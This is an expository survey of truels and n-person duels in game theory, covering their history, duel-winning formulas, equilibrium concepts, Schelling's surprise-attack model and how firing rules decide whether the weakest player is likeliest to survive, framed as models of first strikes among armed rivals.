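# Truels and n-person duels as models of first strikes among several armed actors

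## What a truel is and which rules a model must fix

A truel is a contest among three players in which each can try to eliminate another. An n-person duel is the same contest among any number of players; some papers call it an N-uel or nuel. Each player has an accuracy, the probability that a shot eliminates its target. Choosing whom to shoot at, if anyone, is difficult because a player who eliminates one rival still has another to face. This makes the truel about the simplest model of a first strike among more than two armed parties.

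The idea of a truel predates the theory and appears in Frederick Marryat's novel *Mr. Midshipman Easy* (1836), where three men fight at once, each aiming at the next man round the circle. Truels appeared in puzzle books a century later. *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* cites a collection by Phillips from 1937, nine years before Clark Kinnaird's *Encyclopedia of Puzzles and Pastimes*, which is usually treated as the starting point. In Kinnaird's version, as Ferguson describes it in *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*, three contestants with pistols shoot at one another's balloons in a fixed order until one balloon is left. H. D. Larson restated the problem as a dart game in 1948, and L. Moser solved it.

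Martin Shubik, a game theorist, applied the puzzle to politics in his 1954 essay "Does the Fittest Necessarily Survive?", where a weak country can profit from a quarrel between two strong ones. Wolfram Research's *Are You a Math Genius?* credits that essay with the word "truel", but the word is usually dated to 1964, when Shubik used it in a book. Richard Epstein came up with it independently in 1967. D. Marc Kilgour analysed simultaneous fire in a 1972 paper and firing in turn in papers of 1975 and 1978. Kehagias (2023), in *On the Nash Equilibria of a Duel with Terminal Payoffs*, considers these papers the first rigorous game-theoretic treatment.

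### Rules that change the answer

Kilgour and Steven Brams surveyed the field in 1997 and concluded that the best play "can be very sensitive to slight changes in the rules", a line that *Truel in the Sun* (2020) quotes. One such rule is the order of fire. Players may shoot in a fixed rotation, in an order drawn by lot before each shot, or all at once. Ferguson compares rotation with lots for players whose accuracies are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The player with accuracy 0.6 wins about 19% of the time in rotation and 33% with lots. Simultaneous fire can leave no survivors, which cannot happen when players take turns.

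A modeller must also decide whether to limit the number of rounds or bullets. Players reason backwards from the last shot, so what they expect at the end of the game can determine what they do at the start. Kilgour and Brams describe truels in *Backward Induction is not Robust* in which the outcome depends on whether the number of rounds is odd or even, and on whether the players know when the game will stop.

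A model must also fix whether players may hold fire, which some models forbid. *Static Nuel Games with Terminal Payoff* (2024) proves that an equilibrium exists for any number of players in a model where everyone must shoot at somebody. Such a model can determine whom a player would shoot, but not whether anyone would start shooting, because it rules out a standoff, an equilibrium in which every surviving player holds fire.

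The assumption about what the players want is the one that applies least well to states. Ferguson, and Amengual and Toral in *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, count only a sole survivor as a winner. In *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels*, Bossert, Brams and Kilgour (2000) rank each player's goals: first to survive, then to have as few surviving rivals as possible, and, if exactly one rival survives, for it to be the one the player dislikes less. *Quantum two and three person duels* assigns numbers to a similar ranking: surviving with two others is worth more than nothing, surviving with one other is worth at least as much as that, and surviving alone is worth at least as much as surviving with one other.

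A model must also set the payoff for a standoff. *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* ends the game when all the living players have held fire one after another, and gives everyone zero, the same payoff as death. This assumption makes peace worthless, so somebody has to shoot. Kehagias also gives zero for endless peace but makes death worse than zero, so peace is worth having. Anyone applying a truel result to real rivals should check early how the payoff for a standoff compares with the payoff for death.

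If the players want only to survive, none of them ever needs to fire, because they are all certain to live if they all hold fire. This is true however many players there are. The computer scientist Donald Knuth added that a player who passes, or holds fire, gives the opponent no survival reason to shoot back, a remark that *On the Nash Equilibria of a Simple Discounted Duel* (2023) repeats. Knuth had also argued, in a 1973 paper, that universal passing is optimal only with exactly three players. Chow (1996), in *Archive discussion*, found that argument unsatisfactory and reported that Knuth agreed the paper was seriously flawed. The survival argument does not depend on the 1973 paper, but it proves only that peace can hold. A player who suspects that a rival wants more than survival, or might panic, can no longer be certain that everyone will hold fire.

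Enforceable promises could keep all three players alive. Bossert and colleagues show that when players fire simultaneously and agreements are binding, an outcome in which all three survive is stable, meaning that no player or group can do better by breaking away. Without enforcement, someone shoots in every truel they analyse. These truels all have a fixed number of rounds and players who want fewer rivals.

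### The two-person duel

A truel becomes a duel once one of the three players is dead, so a player deciding whom to shoot needs to know what each possible duel would be worth.

Suppose two players fire alternately until one of them is dead. The first to fire has accuracy *p* and the other has accuracy *q*. Write *f* for the first shooter's chance of winning. The first shooter wins immediately with probability *p*. If both players miss, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), the duel is back where it began and the chance of winning is *f* again. So

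*f* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*f*, which gives *f* = *p* / (*p* + *q* − *pq*).

In a duel between players with accuracies 1/3 and 2/3, the denominator is 1 − 2/9 = 7/9. If the weaker player fires first, they win with probability (1/3)/(7/9) = 3/7. If the stronger player fires first, the stronger wins with probability 6/7 and the weaker with probability 1/7. Shipman, in *Johnson's Irreproducible Result*, also uses 3/7 and 1/7 for the weaker player.

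Firing first rather than second raises either player's chance of winning by 2/7 in this example, and by *pq*/(*p* + *q* − *pq*) in general, so the advantage is largest when both players are good shots. According to Amengual and Toral, a weaker player who fires first is the favourite only if *p* is greater than *q*/(1 + *q*). Against an opponent with accuracy 2/3, that means an accuracy above 0.4, which is why the weaker player here wins only 3/7 of the time even when firing first. If lots decide who fires each shot instead, each player's chance of winning is proportional to accuracy, and the weaker player wins a third of the time.

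### What counts as a solution

Most of these papers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own alone. Amengual and Toral show how players might reason their way to one. Their players A, B and C have accuracies of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, and lots decide who fires next. Suppose A and B both plan to aim at C, while C plans to aim at B. C has a 7.2% chance of winning, which it can raise to 8.5% by aiming at A instead. B then also switches to A, raising its chance from 48.1% to 54.1%. A responds by switching to B, which raises A's chance from 24.2% to 29.0%. After that, no player can gain by switching alone. A's chance was 58% under the original plans, twice what it is at the equilibrium, so an equilibrium need not be an outcome that a given player would have chosen.

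A Nash equilibrium can rest on a threat or promise that a player would not carry out when the time came. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such equilibria by requiring that the strategies also be an equilibrium from every point the game could reach. Suppose three shooters who never miss get one turn each, and each is better off with fewer rivals. The last may promise to hold fire, but would gain by breaking that promise once the other two have used their turns, so they should expect the shot and plan for it.

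Many results depend on a further restriction to stationary strategies, which take account of who is alive and whose turn it is but ignore what happened before. Kehagias shows that this restriction can change the outcome even with two players. In each round, both players decide simultaneously whether to shoot. A player gains *a* by killing the other and loses *b* by dying. The only equilibrium in stationary strategies is for both to shoot in every round, because the other player can shoot without risk at someone who never shoots back. If strategies can depend on earlier rounds, peace can also be an equilibrium. Each player holds fire until the other shoots and then shoots in every round after that, and neither gains by shooting first if *b* is large enough compared with *a*.

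The more accurate the players are, the worse dying must be, relative to the benefit of killing, for them to keep the peace. Kehagias's condition implies that two players who hit half the time will keep the peace if dying is more than 2.5 times as bad as killing is good. For two players who hit nine times in ten, the ratio has to be nearly 11, because the first shot rarely leaves an opponent alive to retaliate. In these games, a player who has been hit cannot shoot back. A model of nuclear powers would have to add this ability, called a second strike. With three players, memory can change who comes out ahead. Ilinskiy, Izmalkov and Savvateev (2022), in *Последовательные труэли*, a Russian paper on sequential truels, construct an equilibrium in which the strongest player is the most likely to survive, whereas the usual finding is that the weakest often is.

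### Pre-emption, prevention and the fear of surprise

An actor's first-strike incentive is how much better it expects to do by striking now than by holding fire. The incentive can come from pre-emption, which is striking because one expects to be struck soon, or from prevention, which is striking because one expects a rival to become more dangerous later. A gunfighter pre-empts if he shoots because his rival is reaching for a gun, and acts preventively if he shoots because his rival has started taking shooting lessons. The standard truel fixes each player's accuracy, so it can represent pre-emption but not prevention, which needs a model where accuracy improves as players wait.

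Two parties are enough to produce a race to pre-empt. *The Instability of Power Sharing* (Brams and Kilgour, 2007) models two parties that agree on a division of power, though either may fire at the other and try to take everything. A party that survives an attack fires back, and if both miss, the agreement stands. The condition for holding fire can be rearranged into the duel formula, so a party keeps the peace only if its share is at least its chance of winning a duel that it starts. With accuracies of 1/3 and 2/3, the weaker party wants at least 3/7 of the power and the stronger at least 6/7, which adds up to 9/7. The two demands exceed the whole whatever the accuracies, because each party counts on having the first shot. No division can satisfy both, so at least one party wants to fire, the other knows it, and both hurry to fire first. Repeating the game does not help if strategies are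 stationary. Damage can help, because inaccurate parties will hold fire if every shot destroys part of what they are fighting over.

Brams and Kilgour give each party something to win, whereas Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, starts from the harder case in which both sides would rather have peace. In his example, an armed householder goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both want the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to shoot, or that the other fears being shot. Schelling assigns each side a payoff of 1 for peace, *h* for a successful surprise attack, −*h* for suffering one, and 0 for a simultaneous attack.

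| One side's payoff | Other side holds fire | Other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | 1 | −*h* |
| Attack | *h* | 0 |

With *h* below 1, neither side has a reason to attack a rival that it trusts. Suppose both sides know there is a probability *P* that the other will attack when it should not, through madness or accident or because its real preferences are different. Holding fire is then worth (1 − *P*) − *Ph* and attacking is worth (1 − *P*)*h*, so holding fire is better as long as *P* is less than 1 − *h*. If *h* is one half, holding fire is better as long as the chance of such an attack is below 50%.

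In this version, mutual suspicion does not build on itself, although Schelling had expected it to. If both probabilities are below the limit, both sides hold fire, and the extra layers of "he thinks that I think" add nothing. If one side's probability is above the limit, both attack, even if the other side has no chance of attacking irrationally, because that side will strike in self-defence and its rival knows it. In one of his examples, where *h* is one half, a side with a 60% chance of irrational attack faces a side with a 20% chance, and both attack. But if the 20% side were visibly unable to launch a surprise attack, it would have nothing to gain by shooting first, the other side would know this, and both would hold fire.

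The spiral does appear when the danger changes how likely each side is to shoot by mistake. Danger can make a householder nervous, and it can lead a state to make its warning system more sensitive. A system set to miss fewer real attacks also raises more false alarms, and a false alarm can set off a "retaliation" against an enemy that has done nothing. A side with a more sensitive system is therefore more dangerous to the other, which then has reason to adjust its own. The process may stabilize or keep escalating, depending on how strongly each side responds. Even if it stabilizes, both sides would be better off with less sensitive settings. Schelling thought the richer side could benefit from financing improvements in its enemy's warning system.

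All of this assumes that a successful strike ends the danger, so that *h* can be a fixed number. With a third armed party, *h* is no longer fixed, because the value of hitting one rival depends on what the other does next. In Shipman's example, three players with accuracies of 1/3, 2/3 and 1 fire in that order. If the weakest player hits the strongest, the middle player fires next, and the weakest survives with probability 1/7. If the middle player hits the strongest instead, the weakest shoots first in the remaining duel and survives with probability 3/7.

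## Three players of unequal accuracy: when the weakest is likeliest to survive

In Shipman's truel, three players with accuracies of 1/3, 2/3 and 1 take turns firing, in that order, until only one survives and wins. Any player may hold fire. *Quantum two and three person duels* gives the weakest player's chances of winning for each opening move, which are easy to derive by starting with the player who fires last.

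The strongest player, who never misses, aims at the middle player. The weakest then gets one shot, which hits a third of the time, so the strongest wins with probability 2/3. If the strongest killed the weakest instead, the middle player would get one shot and hit two times in three, so the strongest would win with probability only 1/3.

The middle player can work this out, so they have to fire at the strongest. If they held fire or shot the weakest, the strongest would be certain to kill them before their next turn.

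That leaves the weakest player, who has three choices. Suppose the weakest holds fire. With probability 2/3 the middle player hits the strongest, and the weakest then starts a duel which the formula for two players makes them win with probability 3/7. With probability 1/3 the middle player misses and dies, and the weakest has one shot at the strongest. The weakest player's chance of winning is

(2/3)(3/7) + (1/3)(1/3) = 25/63, or 39.7%.

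If the weakest fires at the strongest and hits, the middle player gets the first shot in the duel, which the weakest wins with probability only 1/7. After a miss, play continues as if the weakest had held fire, so its chance of surviving is again 25/63. The total is (1/3)(1/7) + (2/3)(25/63) = 59/189. If the weakest fires at the middle player instead, a hit is fatal to the weakest, because the strongest fires next and has only one target left. The total is (2/3)(25/63) = 50/189.

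| What the weakest does first | Weakest wins | Middle wins | Strongest wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds fire | 25/63 (39.7%) | 24/63 (38.1%) | 14/63 (22.2%) |
| Fires at the strongest | 59/189 (31.2%) | 102/189 (54.0%) | 28/189 (14.8%) |
| Fires at the middle player | 50/189 (26.5%) | 48/189 (25.4%) | 91/189 (48.1%) |

A miss does not reduce the weakest player's chance of survival, so the whole loss from firing comes from the shots that hit. A weak player who fires at the strongest here is better off missing. The first-strike incentive is minus 8.5 percentage points, even though the strongest player is deadly and firing carries no direct penalty.

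The weakest player is the most likely to survive for two reasons. The stronger players target each other, so nobody shoots at the weakest while all three are alive. The weakest, by waiting, also gets the first shot at whoever survives. This first shot accounts for most of the 39.7% in this example. If that survivor could fire first instead, the weakest would win with probability only (2/3)(1/7), or 9.5%.

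The weakest player is the most likely to survive, but its chance is only 1/63 higher than the middle player's, and it still dies three times in five. Its lead also depends on which of the two stronger players fires first. If the order is weakest, strongest, middle, the strongest kills the middle player, and the weakest then has one shot with a 1/3 chance of hitting, so the strongest wins with probability 2/3. If the order is drawn at random at the start and then kept, the strongest player wins 44% of the time, the weakest 37% and the middle player 19%.

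### Kilgour's results and their conditions

Kilgour generalised the puzzle in his 1975 paper on truels in which the players fire in turn. He assumed unlimited rounds and stationary strategies, and he excluded equilibria in which a player could switch to another strategy that does at least as well whatever the rivals do. If all three accuracies differ, there is essentially one equilibrium, in which the two stronger players fire at each other and the weakest either holds fire or also fires at the strongest. For many combinations of accuracies, though not all, the weakest player is the most likely to survive.

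Whether the weakest should hold fire depends on all three accuracies. Write *w*, *m* and *s* for the accuracies of the weakest, middle and strongest players, firing in that order. Toral and Amengual, in *Distribution of winners in truel games*, reproduce Kilgour's condition. The weakest should hold fire if

*s*²(1 − *m*)²(1 − *w*) < *m*²*w* + *sm*(1 − *mw*)

and should fire at the strongest if the inequality runs the other way. (In print, the two sets of winning probabilities in that paper stand under each other's condition, so anyone reusing them needs to swap them.)

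When the strongest never misses, the condition for firing reduces to *m* < (1 − *m*)²(1 − *w*). No value of *w* satisfies this once *m* is above about 0.382, so the weakest should then always hold fire. Below that level, the middle player may be too poor a shot to rely on. With accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 1, the weakest wins 15.1% of the time by holding fire and 16.5% by shooting at the strongest. Shooting is better here because the middle player would miss the strongest four times in five, even though a hit by the weakest gives the middle player the first shot in the duel that follows.

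The case just given is a counterexample to Ferguson's statement, which follows Larson and Moser, that the weakest player always fires into the ground until only two players are left. The rule holds for the accuracies in most of the puzzles, and it simplifies the calculation. The truel becomes a duel between the two stronger players, followed by a duel in which the weakest fires first at the winner.

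In *Game of the truel*, Xu (2012) also examines when the worst shot should waste the first bullet, using a version of the puzzle from Simon Singh's book on Fermat's last theorem. Xu asks whether the worst shot and a better one might both be willing to swap turns. With accuracies of 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the weakest and middle players could swap without either losing anything, because the weakest would waste the turn anyway.

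The weakest player can also have the best chance of survival when all three fire at once. *The simultaneous truel* (Kilgour 1971, usually dated 1972 by later authors) models this case. Each player chooses only whom to aim at and cares only about their own survival. The shooting stops when at most one player is alive or when the survivors have fired a set number of times. Kilgour found that in many cases this game has a unique equilibrium, in which the poorest shot is the most likely to survive.

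When all three players fire simultaneously, the weakest loses the advantage of shooting first at the survivor of the other two, but can still have a good chance of surviving if those two target each other. Suppose players with accuracies of 1/3, 2/3 and 1 fire together until at most one is left, with the strongest aiming at the middle player and both of the others aiming at the strongest. The middle player dies in the first round. The strongest survives that round with probability (2/3)(1/3) = 2/9, and then kills the weakest in the next. The weakest therefore survives with probability 7/9, or about 78%.

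Holding fire in the first round would lower the weakest player's chance of survival to 67% here, because their only danger is that the strongest lives to shoot again, and they gain no first shot by waiting. The case for a weak player staying out of a fight between stronger ones therefore depends partly on players taking turns. When everyone can act at once, the weakest may still be the most likely to survive, yet have every reason to join the attack on the strongest.

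Kilgour later dropped the assumption that accuracy determines what happens after the first death. In *Equilibrium points of Infinite Sequential Truels* (Kilgour, 1977), the modeller sets each player's chance of winning each possible duel separately. This matters for rivals whose ability to eliminate someone from a three-way contest differs from their ability to win the contest that follows. Kilgour found all the equilibria of these truels. Some truels have one or more of four previously unknown equilibria, and some have no equilibrium in stationary strategies.

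### Compulsory shots and shooting by lot

In the example, a rule against holding fire lowers the weakest player's chance of winning by 8.5 percentage points, because their best remaining choice is to fire at the strongest. The strongest player's chance falls by 7.4 points because both opponents are now shooting at them. The middle player's chance rises by the total of these two losses, to 54%.

Dorraki, Allison and Abbott (2019) made the same comparison over a wide range of accuracies in *Truels and strategies for survival*. They fixed the strongest player's accuracy at 1, varied the other two players' accuracies in steps of 0.001, and simulated a million truels for each combination, with the weakest firing first and the strongest last. The weakest player was the most likely to survive in some combinations even when it fired at the strongest, but in far more when it held its fire.

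If the players draw lots before every shot, the weakest can no longer secure the first shot in a duel by holding fire. Each player's chance of winning a duel by lot is proportional to their accuracy, so the weakest would rather face the middle player than the strongest. The strongest player's death is the best result for the weakest, who should therefore always fire at the strongest. The middle player should also fire at the strongest, and the strongest should fire at the middle player, since each of them would rather face the weakest in a duel.

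The winning chances follow in two steps. The strongest makes the first hit with probability *s*/(*s* + *m* + *w*), which kills the middle player. Otherwise one of the other two makes it, and the strongest dies. Multiplying by the chances in the duel that follows gives Toral and Amengual's formulas:

- weakest: *w*(*w* + 2*s*) / [(*s* + *w*)(*s* + *m* + *w*)]
- middle: *m* / (*s* + *m* + *w*)
- strongest: *s*² / [(*s* + *w*)(*s* + *m* + *w*)]

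If all three players picked their targets at random, each player's chance of winning would be proportional to accuracy. When they choose targets carefully instead, the strongest player's chance falls, the weakest player's rises by the same amount, and the middle player's stays the same. With accuracies of 1/3, 2/3 and 1, careful targeting lowers the strongest player's chance from 50% to 37.5% and raises the weakest player's from 16.7% to 29.2%.

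That increase isn't enough to put the weakest player ahead. When lots decide who shoots, the most accurate of the same three players is the most likely to win and the least accurate is the least likely. The players' chances of winning differ greatly from one set of rules to another.

| Rule, for accuracies 1/3, 2/3 and 1 | Weakest wins | Middle wins | Strongest wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order weakest, middle, strongest; holding fire allowed | 39.7% | 38.1% | 22.2% |
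| Same order; everyone must shoot | 31.2% | 54.0% | 14.8% |
| Order weakest, strongest, middle; holding fire allowed | 33.3% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Lots before each shot | 29.2% | 33.3% | 37.5% |
| All fire together; everyone must shoot | 77.8% | 0% | 14.8% |

In the last row there is a 7.4% chance that nobody survives.

The weakest player does better with other accuracies. In Amengual and Toral's example, with accuracies of 0.5, 0.8 and 1, the weakest wins 36.2% of the time in equilibrium with lots and the middle player 34.8%, so the strongest comes last. If the same players fire in a fixed order from weakest to strongest, the weakest wins 54.4% of the time and the strongest 10%. In Ferguson's comparison, with accuracies of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the weakest leads under both rules, winning 37.0% of the time with lots and 48.3% in a rotation whose starting order is random. The strongest comes last with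 lots, winning 29.6% of the time, while the middle player comes last in rotation.

Anyone applying the model to real rivals has to decide which of these rules fits. A fixed rotation guarantees each player a turn in which no one else can act. The weakest player's best strategy depends on that guarantee, which few armed rivals have. Drawing lots or firing simultaneously seems closer to a crisis in which anyone might move next, and under both rules the weakest player prefers shooting at the strongest to holding fire.

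### If players could choose their accuracy

If being weak is an advantage, a player might want to be a worse shot. Ferguson tests this by letting the players choose their accuracy before the truel starts. They choose in turn, each seeing the earlier choices, and no two may choose the same accuracy.

Suppose lots decide who shoots. If the first player chooses an accuracy above 0.5, the second goes just below that, and the third just below the second. All three are then almost equally accurate, but the most accurate wins about 1/6 of the time, the middle one 1/3 and the least accurate 1/2. To avoid this, the first player chooses exactly 0.5. The second player's best reply is 1, and the third then goes just below 0.5. The first player wins about 1/4 of the time, the second 1/3 and the third 5/12.

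So the players don't compete to be ever less accurate. The third player does best by being only slightly less accurate than the middle player, who does worse than the perfect shot. Improving can also lower a player's chance of winning. Against rivals with accuracies of 0.5 and 1, a player who went from just under 0.5 to just over it would drop from a 42% chance of winning to 25%, because the strongest player would now aim at them.

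A tiny difference in accuracy probably wouldn't matter this much outside the model. Ferguson's players know one another's accuracies exactly and always act on the ranking, however close it is. States or companies of nearly equal strength would probably disagree about who is ahead, and might not aim at the same rival. The figures of one-half and one-sixth are best read as results for near-equals with perfect information.

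For fire in a fixed order, Ferguson has the players shoot from weakest to strongest, which should favor the weak. The first player chooses an accuracy just below 0.203, the second just below 0.469 and the third chooses 1. Their winning chances are 27%, 30% and 42%, so the perfect shot is now the most likely to survive. The first two chose low accuracies to avoid being undercut, so they often miss the third, who never misses. Being the weakest is therefore no longer an advantage when all players can choose their accuracy, at least when turns are fixed.

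### An equilibrium in which the strongest survives

Kilgour's uniqueness result covers only stationary strategies. Ilinskiy and colleagues use memory and randomising to construct an equilibrium that favours the strongest player. In their game, the middle player fires first, then the strongest, who never misses, and then the weakest. The construction works whenever the weakest player's accuracy is above 0.5.

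In one numerical example, the players have accuracies of 0.8, 0.9 and 1. The middle player goes first and holds fire, and the strongest does the same. The weakest then has to shoot at someone, because a third refusal in a row would end the game in a standoff, which is worth no more to a player than dying.

The weakest player aims at the middle player 82% of the time and at the strongest 18% of the time. If the weakest hits the middle player, the strongest shoots next and wins. If the weakest hits the strongest, the middle player shoots first in the remaining duel and wins it 92% of the time.

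When the weakest player misses, the middle player's response depends on where the weakest aimed. If the weakest aimed at the strongest, the middle player holds fire again and the cycle restarts. If the weakest aimed at the middle player, the middle player shoots at the strongest with probability 0.45 and otherwise holds fire. That shot helps the weakest, who will get the first shot at whoever survives. The weakest is willing to aim at the middle player only because this shot might follow. A stationary strategy cannot include this response, because it depends on where the last shot went.

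The weakest player's randomising also affects whether the other two attack. If the weakest always aimed at the middle player, the middle player would attack the strongest at the outset instead of waiting. If the weakest always aimed at the strongest, the strongest would shoot on the first turn. The 82-18 split leaves the middle player indifferent between attacking and waiting, and gives the strongest a good reason to wait.

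In this equilibrium the strongest player wins 75.3% of the time, the middle player 16.5% and the weakest 8.2%. In the stationary equilibrium, where the two stronger players shoot at each other, the strongest wins 2% of the time, the middle player again 16.5% and the weakest 81.5%. Both equilibria are subgame-perfect, and the accuracies, order and payoffs are identical. The theory alone therefore does not determine whether the strongest player faces near-certain death or has a three-in-four chance of winning, because that depends on which pattern of behaviour everyone expects.

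The construction needs quite special conditions, which limits how much it should reduce confidence in the survival of the weakest. Ilinskiy and colleagues also build a version in which the strongest fires first and the middle player second, if the weakest is accurate enough. But under the rule that three successive refusals to fire end the game, no similar equilibrium exists when the weakest fires first. If the game ends only when everyone holds fire forever, the construction works for every firing order, again if the weakest is accurate enough.

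The zero payoff for peace is a more serious limitation. In the numerical example, shooting gives the weakest player an 8.2% chance of outlasting both rivals and winning the prize. If a standoff were worth more to them than that chance, they would hold fire and let the game end, and this equilibrium would no longer exist. The 8.2% chance is a poor alternative for players who value staying alive alongside two rivals.

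Even if the objection holds, the two stronger players need not fight each other. They can wait together for the weakest to make a mistake, a possibility missed by any analysis limited to stationary strategies.

### Random targets, converts and networks

The weakest player's advantage also depends on aiming at the right rival. Dorraki and colleagues had the weakest player pick a target at random, as if unaware which rival was the better shot, while the two stronger players still aimed at each other. The weakest player was still the most likely to survive for only a narrow range of accuracies, and the middle player was the most likely to survive over the largest range.

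For accuracies of 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the weakest player has a 28.8% chance of surviving if it aims at random, compared with 39.7% if it holds fire. A player who doesn't know who is strongest can still hold fire, so ignorance alone is a weak reason for shooting at random. The greater danger to the weakest is that the stronger players can't tell who is most dangerous, because they may then stop aiming at each other. When all three aim at random and lots decide who shoots, the strongest is most likely to survive.

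Dorraki and colleagues then added the shooter to the list of random targets, and there was no longer any range in which the weakest player was likeliest to survive. When the strongest never misses, shooting at oneself gives the same chance of survival as shooting at the middle player, because a hit leads to the shooter's death in both cases and a miss changes nothing.

The weakest player's advantage fades further when players fight many truels instead of one. Toral and Amengual drew groups of three from a population whose accuracies were spread evenly between 0 and 1. When each shooter was chosen by lot, players with accuracies close to 1 won most often, even though everyone aimed at the strongest opponent. A good shot suffers when the other two are also good, but often meets opponents who can do little harm. When players shot in a fixed order, from weakest to strongest, those with an accuracy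 of about 0.57 won most often.

Amengual and Toral reinterpret the truel as an argument among three people with different opinions, in which a hit converts a player instead of removing them. Accuracy becomes the chance of converting someone. A convert then argues for the new opinion, and the game continues until all three agree. Each person still tries to convert the most persuasive opponent. With accuracies of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, the most persuasive person's opinion prevails 38.6% of the time and the least persuasive person's 23.4%. In the ordinary truel with lots, the weakest of these three was the most likely to survive. The strongest does better here because converting a rival adds an ally, whereas killing one only removes an opponent. Conflicts in which the winner takes over the loser's resources seem closer to this version.

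More of the strong also survive than of the weak in simulations where each player occupies a node in a network and fights truels with neighbours. The network is scale-free, meaning that a few nodes have very many links and most have few. The players come in three types with different accuracies, and they aim at the strongest opponent of another type. This targeting rule probably accounts for some of the result, because it stops the strongest players from shooting one another, and the weakest player's advantage depends on the strong mainly targeting one another.

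### How large a gap removes the advantage

Under the formulas for a truel with lots, the weakest player has a better chance of surviving than the strongest only if *w*² + 2*ws* is greater than *s*², or equivalently if *w* is more than about 0.414 times *s*. Once the strongest is more than about 2.4 times as accurate as the weakest, the weakest cannot be the likeliest to survive, whatever the middle player's accuracy.

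At the other end, if *w* is more than 0.618 times *s*, the weakest player is the most likely to win whatever the value of *m*. Between the two limits, the middle player is more likely to win than the weakest if *m* is greater than *w*(*w* + 2*s*)/(*s* + *w*). Only the ratios between the accuracies matter, so players with accuracies of 0.05, 0.08 and 0.1 have the same chances of winning as players with 0.5, 0.8 and 1.

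With a fixed firing order, the weakest player can be further behind in accuracy and still be the most likely to survive. The following table shows the accuracy the weakest must exceed for this to happen, assuming the strongest never misses.

| Middle player's accuracy | Order weakest, middle, strongest | Lots before each shot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| 2/3 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
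| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

With accuracies of 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the weakest player is only narrowly the most likely to survive. If the weakest player's accuracy fell from 0.333 to 0.3, the middle player would have the best chance of survival, at 40.6% against the weakest player's 36.1%. In this order of fire, a weakest player with an accuracy below about 0.26 never has the best chance against a perfect shot, whatever the middle player's accuracy. If the strongest fires before the middle player, the weakest needs an accuracy above 0.5 to be the most likely survivor.

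Amengual and Toral map which player is likeliest to survive for every combination of accuracies in which the strongest never misses. When lots decide who shoots, the strongest player has the largest region of the map, 52% of the area according to the formulas, compared with 28% for the weakest and 19% for the middle player. When the players shoot in a fixed order from weakest to strongest, the strongest player's region is considerably smaller and the weakest is the favourite more often.

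The weakest player therefore does best when it is somewhat less dangerous than the other two but still a credible threat. A very weak player also escapes attention while the others fight, but then has to face the survivor and usually loses.

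## Three perfect shots: how the end of the game decides whether anyone fires

If no player ever misses, the result depends on who can still shoot after a kill rather than on accuracy. Bossert and colleagues analyse truels of this kind. The players fire either one at a time in a fixed order or all at once, and anyone may hold fire. They know the maximum number of rounds in advance, and the truel stops early once at most one player is alive.

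A player's antagonist is the rival it dislikes more. The antagonist's death matters less to the player than surviving or having fewer rivals. If the player dies, it would prefer that nobody survive. Its next choice is that only the other rival survives, then that only its antagonist does, and the worst outcome is that both rivals survive. The survival of all three players ranks fourth of the eight outcomes, below surviving with one rival or none and just above the death of everyone.

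### One round, firing in turn

Backward induction solves a game like this from the end. We first work out what the player with the last move will do, knowing that nobody can reply, then use that answer to find the best move before it, and so on back to the start.

Suppose A, B and C get one shot each, in that order, and C's antagonist is B. If all three are still alive when C's turn comes, C will kill B. C will also kill B if B has shot A, so B can survive only by shooting C. A, who goes first, holds fire, because if A shot either rival, the other would kill A. A and B survive, and B fires the only shot.

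The same two survive if C's antagonist is A and B's is C. B is in no danger from C then, but would rather live alongside A. The exception is when A is the antagonist of both B and C. B can then hold fire and let C kill A, which leaves B with the companion it prefers. In that case A will die whatever it does, because any rival it spares will shoot it. A does best to kill its own antagonist, and the remaining rival then kills A and survives alone.

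Each player dislikes one of the two rivals more than the other, which makes eight possible patterns. B survives in seven of them, A in six and C in only one. C has the only shot that nobody can retaliate against, and in half the patterns B kills C to prevent it.

*Truel in the Sun* gives similar advice for three perfect shots with one bullet each. The first shooter, A, should miss on purpose. A is then harmless, and B and C fight each other. The advice fails if B and C both dislike A more than each other, because C still has a bullet and would rather shoot even a harmless A than B.

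### Several rounds, firing in turn

With two or more rounds, exactly one player survives. After any kill, the killer's remaining rival fires next, and with only two players left it shoots immediately. A player who kills before the end therefore dies on the following turn, so its choice of target in effect decides which rival will be the sole survivor.

Someone shoots anyway, because one player is certain to be killed in the last round and has nothing to lose by firing a round earlier. In one case, each player most dislikes the one who fires next, so A most dislikes B, B most dislikes C, and C most dislikes A.

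If there is only one round, B shoots C, and A and B survive.

If a round is added before this one, C knows that if all three reach the last round, it will die and both its rivals will live, which is its worst outcome. C would therefore shoot A on its first turn, after which B would kill C and survive alone, so B is content to wait. A, who fires first, foresees that if it waits, it will die and B, its antagonist, will win. A would rather C won, so it shoots B, and C then kills A and is the sole survivor.

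With three rounds, C would win if everyone reached the second, so C is content to hold fire in the first. B isn't, because B would then die and its antagonist, C, would win. A can therefore win by holding fire on its first turn, since B will shoot C and A can then kill B.

| Known number of rounds | What happens | Who survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B shoots C | A and B |
| 2 | A shoots B, then C shoots A | C |
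| 3 | B shoots C, then A shoots B | A |
| 4 | A shoots B, then C shoots A | C |

The winner keeps alternating as rounds are added. Kilgour and Brams call this the parity problem and regard it as a sign that backward induction is not robust, although the reasoning is sound for each length of game. A player who miscounts by one round can die as a result. If A believes that a three-round truel has two rounds, it shoots B at once and dies, when it could have won by waiting. If the dislikes run the other way round the circle, B survives whenever there is more than one round, so parity no longer matters.

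*King of the Hill* (2016) illustrates the odd-even effect with a puzzle about a sleeping lamb and a line of lions. The first lion may eat the lamb, but the second may then eat the first lion, and so on down the line. Every lion would like to eat, but would rather go hungry than be eaten. A single lion eats the lamb. If there are two, the first holds back, because the second would eat it. If there are three, the first can eat safely, because the second will hold back for fear of the third. The lamb therefore dies if the number of lions is odd and lives if it is even. This result depends on every lion reasoning correctly, which few people would trust a hundred lions to do.

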